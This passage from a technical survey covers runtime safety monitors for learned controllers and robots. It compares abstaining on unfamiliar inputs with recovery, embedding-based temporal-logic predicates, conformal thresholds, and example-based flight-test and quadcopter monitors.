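In Lin and colleagues' cartpole experiment, many runs were unlike the training data but still safe. The team had trained the controller, a neural network with one hidden layer of 64 neurons, under a single setting of gravity, pole length and pole mass. A trajectory's likelihood given the training trajectories peaked at that setting and dropped sharply elsewhere.

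Changing the pole's mass is the clearest example of a harmless change, because on average the controller kept the pole up across the whole range tested. When other changes made the system less safe, the robustness fell along with the number of safe steps, so it separated harmful changes from harmless ones far better than the likelihood did.

The sharp drop is partly due to how the team measured likelihood. They used kernel density estimation, which centres a bell curve on each training run. A 20-step run consists of 80 numbers, four for each step, and a run that differs from a training run by one curve width in every number is e⁴⁰ times less probable under that curve than the training run itself. A coarser measure of similarity would probably have fallen less sharply.

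The comparison also favours robustness because Lin and colleagues calculated it from what happened in each simulation, which made it close to the definition of safety in this test. A real monitor has to predict robustness. The experiment therefore shows that unfamiliar runs can be safe, but not that a monitor can still forecast safety in unfamiliar conditions. In the corridor, the simple conformal margin's coverage dropped under strong lidar noise, so the forecasts did become less trustworthy.

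### Whether to abstain in unfamiliar conditions

Many systems respond to unfamiliar data by abstaining, which means that the learned component stops making decisions and something else takes over. Lin and Lee call this "detect and abstain" and object that it produces inaction, which is especially harmful when no person is available to help. They propose to "monitor and recover" instead, by predicting safety directly and correcting the data the learned component receives. In their group's recovery method, a program trained by reinforcement learning chooses a sequence of image corrections, such as removing noise or evening out contrast, that brings the images closer to the training data. This partly restored the accuracy of image classifiers. The method still needs a measure of unfamiliarity, but uses it to guide the corrections rather than to decide when to abstain.

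Tests on robots provide some evidence that recovery can work. Santhanam and colleagues' arm pauses for a few seconds, then shifts about two centimetres, and finally restarts from a position similar to ones that have worked before. With obstructions and other anomalies, it reached the door handle in 15 of 20 trials, compared with none of 20 without the monitor. For a second robot, which placed a toy apple in a bowl, the monitor raised the success rate only from 48% to 60%. The rate without any anomalies was 56%. In *RoboMonitor* (2026), a packing robot detected 15 of 18 failures and recovered from 13 of them, with no false triggers in 40 trials. In all these tasks the robot could stop and try again, which a car at speed often can't do.

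In a related objection to abstaining, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that engineers should judge a monitor by how many wrong predictions it discards, because a good score at spotting unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, applied this standard to monitors for a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Their unfamiliarity monitor flags images with extreme brightness, saturation, edge content or entropy (a measure of how varied the pixel values are). Their model-failure monitor flags images when the values in the network's last layer are unlike those behind its correct detections. Each figure below is a percentage of all images in its row.

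| Images | Wrong predictions | Unfamiliarity monitor: wrong / correct rejected | Model-failure monitor: wrong / correct rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 20.2 | 4.1 / 15.0 | 4.0 / 6.6 |
| Medium fog | 26.1 | 19.9 / 58.7 | 5.7 / 8.6 |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6 | 6.0 / 13.4 | 6.2 / 10.8 |
| Severe noise | 81.6 | 81.6 / 18.4 | 4.7 / 8.5 |

On ordinary images, 21% of the predictions that the unfamiliarity monitor rejected were wrong, compared with 20% in the whole set, so it did little better than rejecting images at random. Medium fog made the network only slightly worse, yet the monitor rejected 79% of the images. These results support Lin and Lee. The results for severe noise support the other side. Most predictions were wrong, and the unfamiliarity monitor rejected every image, while the model-failure monitor caught only one error in 17. The model-failure monitor relies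 on the network's internal values, so it can fail along with the network. Neither monitor worked well on frosted blur, which spoils the image without making the four measured properties extreme.

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other. Combined with a third monitor that checks the aircraft's position and attitude, they caught about half of the errors in the ordinary set but also needlessly rejected 31% of all images, which the team considers too many for safety-critical use. The network can also give a confident answer for a normal-looking image without having found the features it needs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking for those features directly.

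Some methods try to ignore harmless shifts. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) tests whether a model's errors have grown, regardless of changes in its inputs, and *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests whether a model's average performance has fallen too far below normal. Both limit false alarms. Luo and colleagues object that an alarm based on performance may come too late. A bolt can loosen for weeks without affecting a machine's performance and then fall out. A monitor that checks for any change could have detected the loosening.

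The best argument for keeping an unfamiliarity signal in a monitor that predicts safety is that, before forecasts fail, it may be the only evidence that the error margin is too small. When a road freezes, for example, the margin is still based on dry roads, and an adaptive margin widens only after forecasts have failed. Unfamiliarity alone can justify driving more slowly or requiring a larger clearance, but not an emergency stop.

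Two recent safety filters for robots with world models apply this caution differently. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, found that filters of this type can overconfidently classify risky unfamiliar situations as safe. Their filter treats high uncertainty in the world model as itself a hazard and steers the robot away from it in advance. The filter in *When World Models Lie* uses adaptive conformal prediction to turn observed prediction errors into a range of states the robot might be in, then judges safety by the worst state in that range. In simulation and on real hardware, it reduced failures compared with earlier filters while the robot still completed its tasks. It interferes little when the model is accurate but can respond only after the model has made a mistake, whereas Seo and colleagues' filter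 can act before the first mistake if the model's uncertainty rises where its predictions are wrong.

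## Using stored examples when the safety variables cannot be measured

Most of the monitors described so far evaluate a formula about quantities they can measure or predict, such as the distance to a wall. However, a robot arm with only a camera has no sensor reading for whether its gripper is holding a cup, and checking whether a manoeuvre overloads an aircraft's structure may require an analysis far too slow to run in flight. In such cases, engineers can store images or states they know to be safe or unsafe and compare the current one with them, or they can train a network on past runs for which they know the true values.

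### Predicates made from reference images

Embedding temporal logic (ETL) keeps the operators of signal temporal logic but replaces inequalities about measured quantities with comparisons between images. *Pretrained Embeddings as a Behavior Specification Mechanism* (Kapoor, Hammer and colleagues, 2025) introduced it for robot planning, and *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses it for monitoring. Both rely on an encoder, a neural network that turns an image into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Similar scenes tend to have similar embeddings, so the distance between two embeddings can indicate how similar the scenes are.

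To define a predicate, engineers choose one or more reference images, a distance function, a threshold, and a rule for combining the distances to several references. With the minimum, the predicate is true when the current image is within the threshold of at least one reference. With the maximum, the image must be within the threshold of all of them. The robustness value is the threshold minus the combined distance, and "not", "and", "always" and the other operators work as in STL.

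Kapoor and colleagues illustrate this with a requirement that a gripper never grasp an object. The reference images show the object ungrasped, the rule is the minimum, and the threshold is 0.409.

| Frame | Distance to the nearest reference | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.327 | 0.082 |
| 13 | 0.374 | 0.035 |
| 14 | 0.403 | 0.006 |
| 15 | 0.427 | −0.018 |

The "always" operator takes the smallest value, −0.018 (the paper prints −0.019, presumably because of rounding), so the monitor reports a violation. Frame 15 does show the gripper holding the object.

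This monitor detects the grasp when it happens, not before, because it evaluates only images the camera has already taken. An earlier alarm would require predicted embeddings, for example from a world model. The main attraction of ETL is that engineers can monitor for a new situation by supplying new reference images instead of training a new detector, although they still need labelled runs to set the threshold.

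### Setting the distance threshold

A distance of 0.4 has no meaning outside one encoder, so the threshold has to come from data. Kapoor and colleagues tried two methods, both using held-out runs with every frame labeled. One method tries each observed distance as the threshold and keeps the one with the highest F1 score. The other, a conformal method, records the largest distance in each calibration run among the frames where the situation really holds, then applies the usual conformal rank to these distances. With 40 calibration runs and δ = 0.1, the threshold is the 37th smallest recorded distance. In a new run, the predicate will then be true at every frame where it should be, with a probability of at least 0.9.

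Whether this guarantee prevents accidents depends on what the reference images show. If they show a hazard, such as a car close to an obstacle, the guarantee limits missed violations. If they show the safe condition, as in the gripper example, it limits false alarms instead, and a wider threshold makes violations harder to detect. With a threshold of 0.43, the monitor would have missed the grasp in frame 15. Engineers who want to limit missed violations should therefore collect images of the hazard and write a formula that forbids it.

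The conformal threshold is also not always the more cautious of the two, although it is meant to favour recall. The table compares the two thresholds for a simulated car and a simulated robot arm.

| Situation to recognise | Recall / precision, F1 threshold | Recall / precision, conformal threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Car at its goal | 0.83 / 0.87 | 0.93 / 0.79 |
| Car near the obstacle | 0.94 / 0.69 | 0.92 / 0.70 |
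| Arm has grasped the object | 0.999 / 0.971 | 0.883 / 0.976 |
| Arm has placed the object | 1.000 / 0.901 | 0.916 / 0.926 |

The conformal threshold missed more frames than the F1 threshold in three of the four cases. At δ = 0.1, the conformal threshold may miss frames in one run out of ten, whereas the F1 threshold will be wide enough to catch nearly all of them if the situation is easy to recognise. Using the larger of the two thresholds would keep the conformal guarantee, because a wider threshold can only add detections.

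### Results with robot arms

On three simulated tasks, Kapoor and colleagues compared the F1 scores of ETL and two detectors of unfamiliar images. PCA-kmeans measures how far an image's embedding is from clusters of embeddings from successful runs, and logpZO uses a generative model of those embeddings to score how unusual a new embedding is.

| Method | Stacking blocks | Sorting blocks | Pick and place | Average |
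|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-kmeans | 0.852 | 0.585 | 0.815 | 0.751 |
| logpZO | 0.844 | 0.534 | 0.992 | 0.790 |
| ETL, F1 threshold | 0.897 | 0.593 | 0.961 | 0.817 |
| ETL, conformal threshold | 0.887 | 0.556 | 0.923 | 0.789 |

ETL's lead is small and disappears when the conformal threshold is used. A better reason to use ETL is that its alarms refer to a situation somebody chose, whereas alarms from the other two methods indicate only that something is unusual.

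ETL was also tested on five tasks from DROID, a collection of recordings from real robot arms. Each task had two to four phases. ETL recognised the current phase with an average F1 of 0.813 and got the order of the phases right in four tasks. Qwen2-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about images, scored 0.390 and got the order right in two. It is a small model from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence of how current models of this kind would perform.

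The predicate for "released" performed badly on 15 further recordings in which an arm grasps an object and then releases it. It had a recall of 1.000 but a precision of 0.162, and it agreed with the correct labels in 16.3% of frames, so it must have been true in almost every frame. An open gripper looks much the same when approaching an object as it does just after releasing one. The monitor still scored 100% for recognising that the release followed the grasp, but that score means little, because every recording contained both events in that order and a predicate that is nearly always true is also true after the grasp.

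### What distance between embeddings measures

The open gripper shows that an encoder can place two images close together even though they differ in the respect that matters. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Dubost and colleagues, 2026) measures how common this is. For pairs of images from five simulated tasks, it compares the distance between the embeddings with the true difference in task-relevant quantities, such as an object's position and orientation. The rank correlation between the two is 1 if they put the pairs in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. It ranged from 0.46 to 0.85 for DINO-WM, a world model built on a general-purpose image encoder. For LeWM, which learns its own encoder, it ranged from 0.00, on a task in which the robot manipulates a cube, to 0.52.

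LeWM's embeddings did contain most of the missing information, since a separately trained decoder could recover it accurately. The distance between embeddings still missed it because each direction adds twice its variance to the average squared distance. Suppose, for illustration, that one direction records the lighting and has a variance of 100, while another records the cube's position and has a variance of 1. Lighting then contributes 200 to the average squared distance and position only 2. A decoder can learn to amplify the position, but a plain distance leaves each direction at its original scale.

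A poor distance measure does less damage to a monitor than to a planner, because a monitor's predicate only has to separate near from far. In a small simulated world of two rooms, Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, found that the average embedding distance rose from 15.9 for positions less than 20 units apart to 20.0 for positions 60 to 80 units apart, then stayed almost flat before falling slightly. A threshold on this distance could still pick out many of the nearest positions. But the robustness value would be nearly the same at 80 units from a hazard as at 200, so it would give no early warning of an approach.

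One remedy is to train a small extra network that reshapes the embeddings. In *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025), a user specifies a hazard with a single image, and a safety filter steers the robot away from anything similar. In a simulated car test, the filter had a false positive rate of 48% with the raw embeddings and 8% with the extra network. The reported precision and recall imply that a false positive here is an unsafe state judged safe, which is more serious than a false alarm. Hu and colleagues instead change how the encoder is trained, so that embedding distances follow the true differences. This raised planning success by 2.5 to 10.2 percentage points with one of their planners, but they did not test it in a monitor.

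Both remedies need the true positions during training, which makes ETL less appealing. Engineers who have those positions can also train a network to output the quantities in the formula, without using distances between images.

### One calibration for many formulas

Hoxha and colleagues use this approach. Their "late" monitor, whose margins appeared in the section on past prediction errors, is meant to let an operator change the requirement without retraining or collecting new data.

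At the simulated crossroads, the monitor uses seven quantities, including clearance in several directions and a speed margin, and five windows, which reach back 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps. For each quantity and window, the network estimates the minimum, which is the robustness of an "always" formula, and the maximum, which is the robustness of an "eventually" formula. That makes 7 × 5 × 2 = 70 basic formulas. An operator can combine any of them with "and" and "or".

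To calibrate all 70 estimates at once, a program picks a random moment in each calibration run and finds how far the network overestimated each value. It divides each error by a scale for that value, so that large and small quantities are comparable, and keeps only the largest result from each run. The conformal rule turns these results into a single number, which the program multiplies by each value's scale to get that value's margin. With probability at least 1 − δ, none of the 70 estimates at a random moment in a new run is too high by more than its margin.

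This is enough for every combination because "and" takes a minimum and "or" takes a maximum, and the minimum or maximum of lower bounds is a lower bound for the combination. Suppose the network estimates a robustness of 1.2 for clearance in front and 0.9 for clearance to the left, with margins of 0.5 and 0.3 (invented figures). The true values are then at least 0.7 and 0.6, so the robustness of "front and left" is at least 0.6 and that of "front or left" is at least 0.7. The monitor therefore does not have to divide δ among the formulas the way the original indirect method divided it among time steps.

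"Not" would break this argument because it turns a lower bound into an upper one, so engineers who need the opposite of a quantity have to include it as a separate quantity. They also have to include any formula with nested temporal operators as a basic formula from the start. Hoxha and colleagues prove that no smaller set of outputs would support the same combinations in this way. A human operator may ask for any basic formula on its own, so any sufficient set must let the monitor recover all 70 values.

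The "early" monitor, which stores its estimates of the seven current values, is more flexible because it can also handle nested operators over the last 16 steps. In the crossroads results given earlier, its margin was smaller than the late monitor's over one step but four times as large over 16 steps.

Hoxha and colleagues calculated those margins for the specific formula, from only the errors in its parts, instead of using the shared margins that cover all the formulas. When the formula changes, the program recalculates the margin from stored errors. This is quick and gives a smaller margin, but the stated probability then applies to only one formula at a time.

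The late monitor's advantage also depends on the type of guarantee. When the bound has to hold throughout a run, the late monitor's margin for front clearance over 16 steps was still smaller than the early monitor's at the crossroads (5.61 against 6.67), but about twice as large on recorded Waymo traffic (8.78 against 4.27).

Combining requirements makes both monitors much more cautious. Hoxha and colleagues joined three safety-critical requirements with "and" on the Waymo data, using the guarantee for one random moment. The three requirements held together at 34% of moments, but the late monitor classified only 2.6% of moments as safe and the early monitor only 0.2%. Monitors that confirm safety this rarely are of little use, even if they support any formula the operator can write.

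The Waymo test was also easier than driving with a camera. Hoxha and colleagues drew small overhead pictures from the vehicles' recorded positions, so nothing was hidden behind a lorry or lost in glare. They trained on 50,000 scenes in which they knew the true value of every quantity.

### Comparing a forecast with unsafe and safe examples

For some requirements, nobody can supply values of the safety variables for every moment of training, but engineers can still judge whether a finished run was safe. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) considers test pilots who fly aggressive manoeuvres in aircraft whose exact behaviour is still uncertain. The pilots need a signal to abort before the aircraft exceeds a limit. The paper's method requires only a record of whether and when each simulated run became unsafe.

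The team simulated a rudder doublet, in which the pilot applies full rudder one way for a second and then the other way for a second. Each simulated aircraft had slightly different parameters. A run became unsafe when the sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g. A pilot can check this limit directly, so it stood in for requirements that need a long structural analysis or an expert's judgement.

At each moment, the monitor takes the last three readings of six quantities, including roll rate, yaw rate and sideways acceleration. A linear model predicts the same six quantities 0.25 seconds ahead. The monitor then compares this forecast with stored forecasts from past runs. The unsafe examples are forecasts made 0.25 seconds before a failure, and the safe ones come from runs that never failed. The score is

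(squared distance to the nearest unsafe example) − (squared distance to the nearest safe example),

so a low score means danger. If the squared distances are 0.04 and 0.25 (invented figures), the score is −0.21.

To find the alarm threshold, a program calculates this score for every unsafe example, leaving that example out of the comparison, and ranks the results. With 50 unsafe examples and a permitted miss rate of 0.1, the threshold is the 46th smallest score, and the monitor raises an alarm when a score is at or below it. Reusing the examples avoids setting some aside for calibration, which matters when failures are rare. The method comes from an earlier paper with the same lead author, *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025).

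Calibration uses only unsafe runs, so the guarantee limits the share of unsafe runs that the monitor misses. This is more useful for safety than the guarantee for a conformal margin on robustness, which limits missed violations only as a share of all runs. However, calibration requires examples of failure. With 50 of them, the lowest miss rate it can guarantee is 1 in 51, or about 2%. The guarantee does not limit false alarms.

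Feldman and colleagues built the flight-test monitor ten times, each from a new dataset with 50 unsafe runs, and tested it on 500 trajectories. As they varied the permitted miss rate, the average measured miss rate stayed below it. At the same permitted miss rates, the monitor raised fewer false alarms than three of four alternatives: a version that compared raw readings without a forecast, a version that compressed the readings by a standard statistical method, and a rule based on the current sideways acceleration.

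The fourth alternative did better than the monitor. It used the same forecast but ignored the examples and scored only the size of the predicted sideways acceleration. Its measured miss rate was slightly above the permitted rate, which the team attributes to averaging over only ten datasets. If engineers can calculate the requirement for a predicted state, they should therefore use it and keep the examples for requirements they cannot calculate in time.

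The pilot sees a number between 0 and 1, the highest permitted miss rate at which the monitor would still raise an alarm. The team calls it a measure of risk, but it compares the present with past failures and ignores how rare failures are, so a value of 0.5 does not mean a 50% chance of failure. The warning time is a quarter of a second, roughly how long a person takes to react to a simple signal, so the pilot has almost no time to change the aircraft's path. A longer forecast would help, but it would probably be less accurate. The linear model also had an easy task because the simulated aircraft was itself linear.

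### Distances that suit the examples

The guarantee on missed failures holds for any measure of distance, because the threshold adapts to the distances it produces. A poor measure causes more false alarms. Feldman and colleagues tested this in the earlier paper with a simulated quadcopter that uses a camera to steer through a gate. A team member watched 200 flights and stopped any that seemed likely to miss the gate, which gave 45 unsafe examples. The monitor then compared new images with stored ones using several kinds of embedding.

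The average miss rate stayed within the permitted limit for all the encoders. Principal component analysis, a simple statistical method fitted to images from this task, produced fewer false alarms than CLIP, a large encoder trained on general images. It also did better than a neural network trained on the same images when only 100 safe flights were available. A bigger or more general encoder is therefore not always better for a monitor that works in one place.

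The examples also reflect the judgement of the person who labelled them. A cautious observer stops flights earlier, so a monitor built from that observer's examples also raises alarms earlier. When two people label flights, Feldman and colleagues suggest building a separate set of suspect states from each person's examples and checking how many of the other person's examples each set covers. If the two people disagree, engineers can keep both sets and raise an alarm when the system enters either one.

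### Failures that the examples or images do not show

A stored set of failures represents only the kinds of failure that somebody has seen or simulated. Feldman and colleagues tested this with a quadcopter in a room with obstacles on both sides. They used 25 unsafe examples and permitted a miss rate of 5%. When all the examples came from flights that started on one side, the miss rate climbed as more of the test flights started on the other. The miss rate stayed near 5% for every mixture of test flights when a quarter of the flights used to collect examples started on the other side. A few examples of each kind of failure can be enough, but engineers have to know which kinds to look for.

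Acting on the alarms can also produce new kinds of failure. In another simulation, the quadcopter hit an obstacle in 52% of flights. It still crashed in 32% when its planner treated the states near past failures as forbidden, mostly at the corners of obstacles, where the examples left gaps. Switching to a previously recorded safe path after an alarm reduced the crash rate to 14%. The switch doesn't change how the quadcopter behaves before the alarm, so the examples still describe its behaviour up to that point.

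More examples do not help if the sensor cannot register the hazard. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a task in which a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72 °C. The safety filter failed in 17 of 20 trials with an ordinary camera, but succeeded in all 20 when an infrared camera was added. In a second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle of rice. The camera showed spills clearly, but a full bottle looked the same as an empty one until the rice came out. The camera-only model put the chance of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor made this mistake once in 50 trials.

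Kim and colleagues propose a test that engineers can run before they rely on a camera. They train a simple classifier to predict the safety label from the embedding and calculate how much of the uncertainty about the label it removes. For the wax, it removed about 22% with the ordinary camera and 80% with the infrared camera. The classifier's accuracy, 87% and 97% respectively, understates this difference because most moments are safe. If the robot will have only an ordinary camera when it operates, engineers can still include infrared images in the training data. In the team's tests, this made the arm safer but also more cautious.
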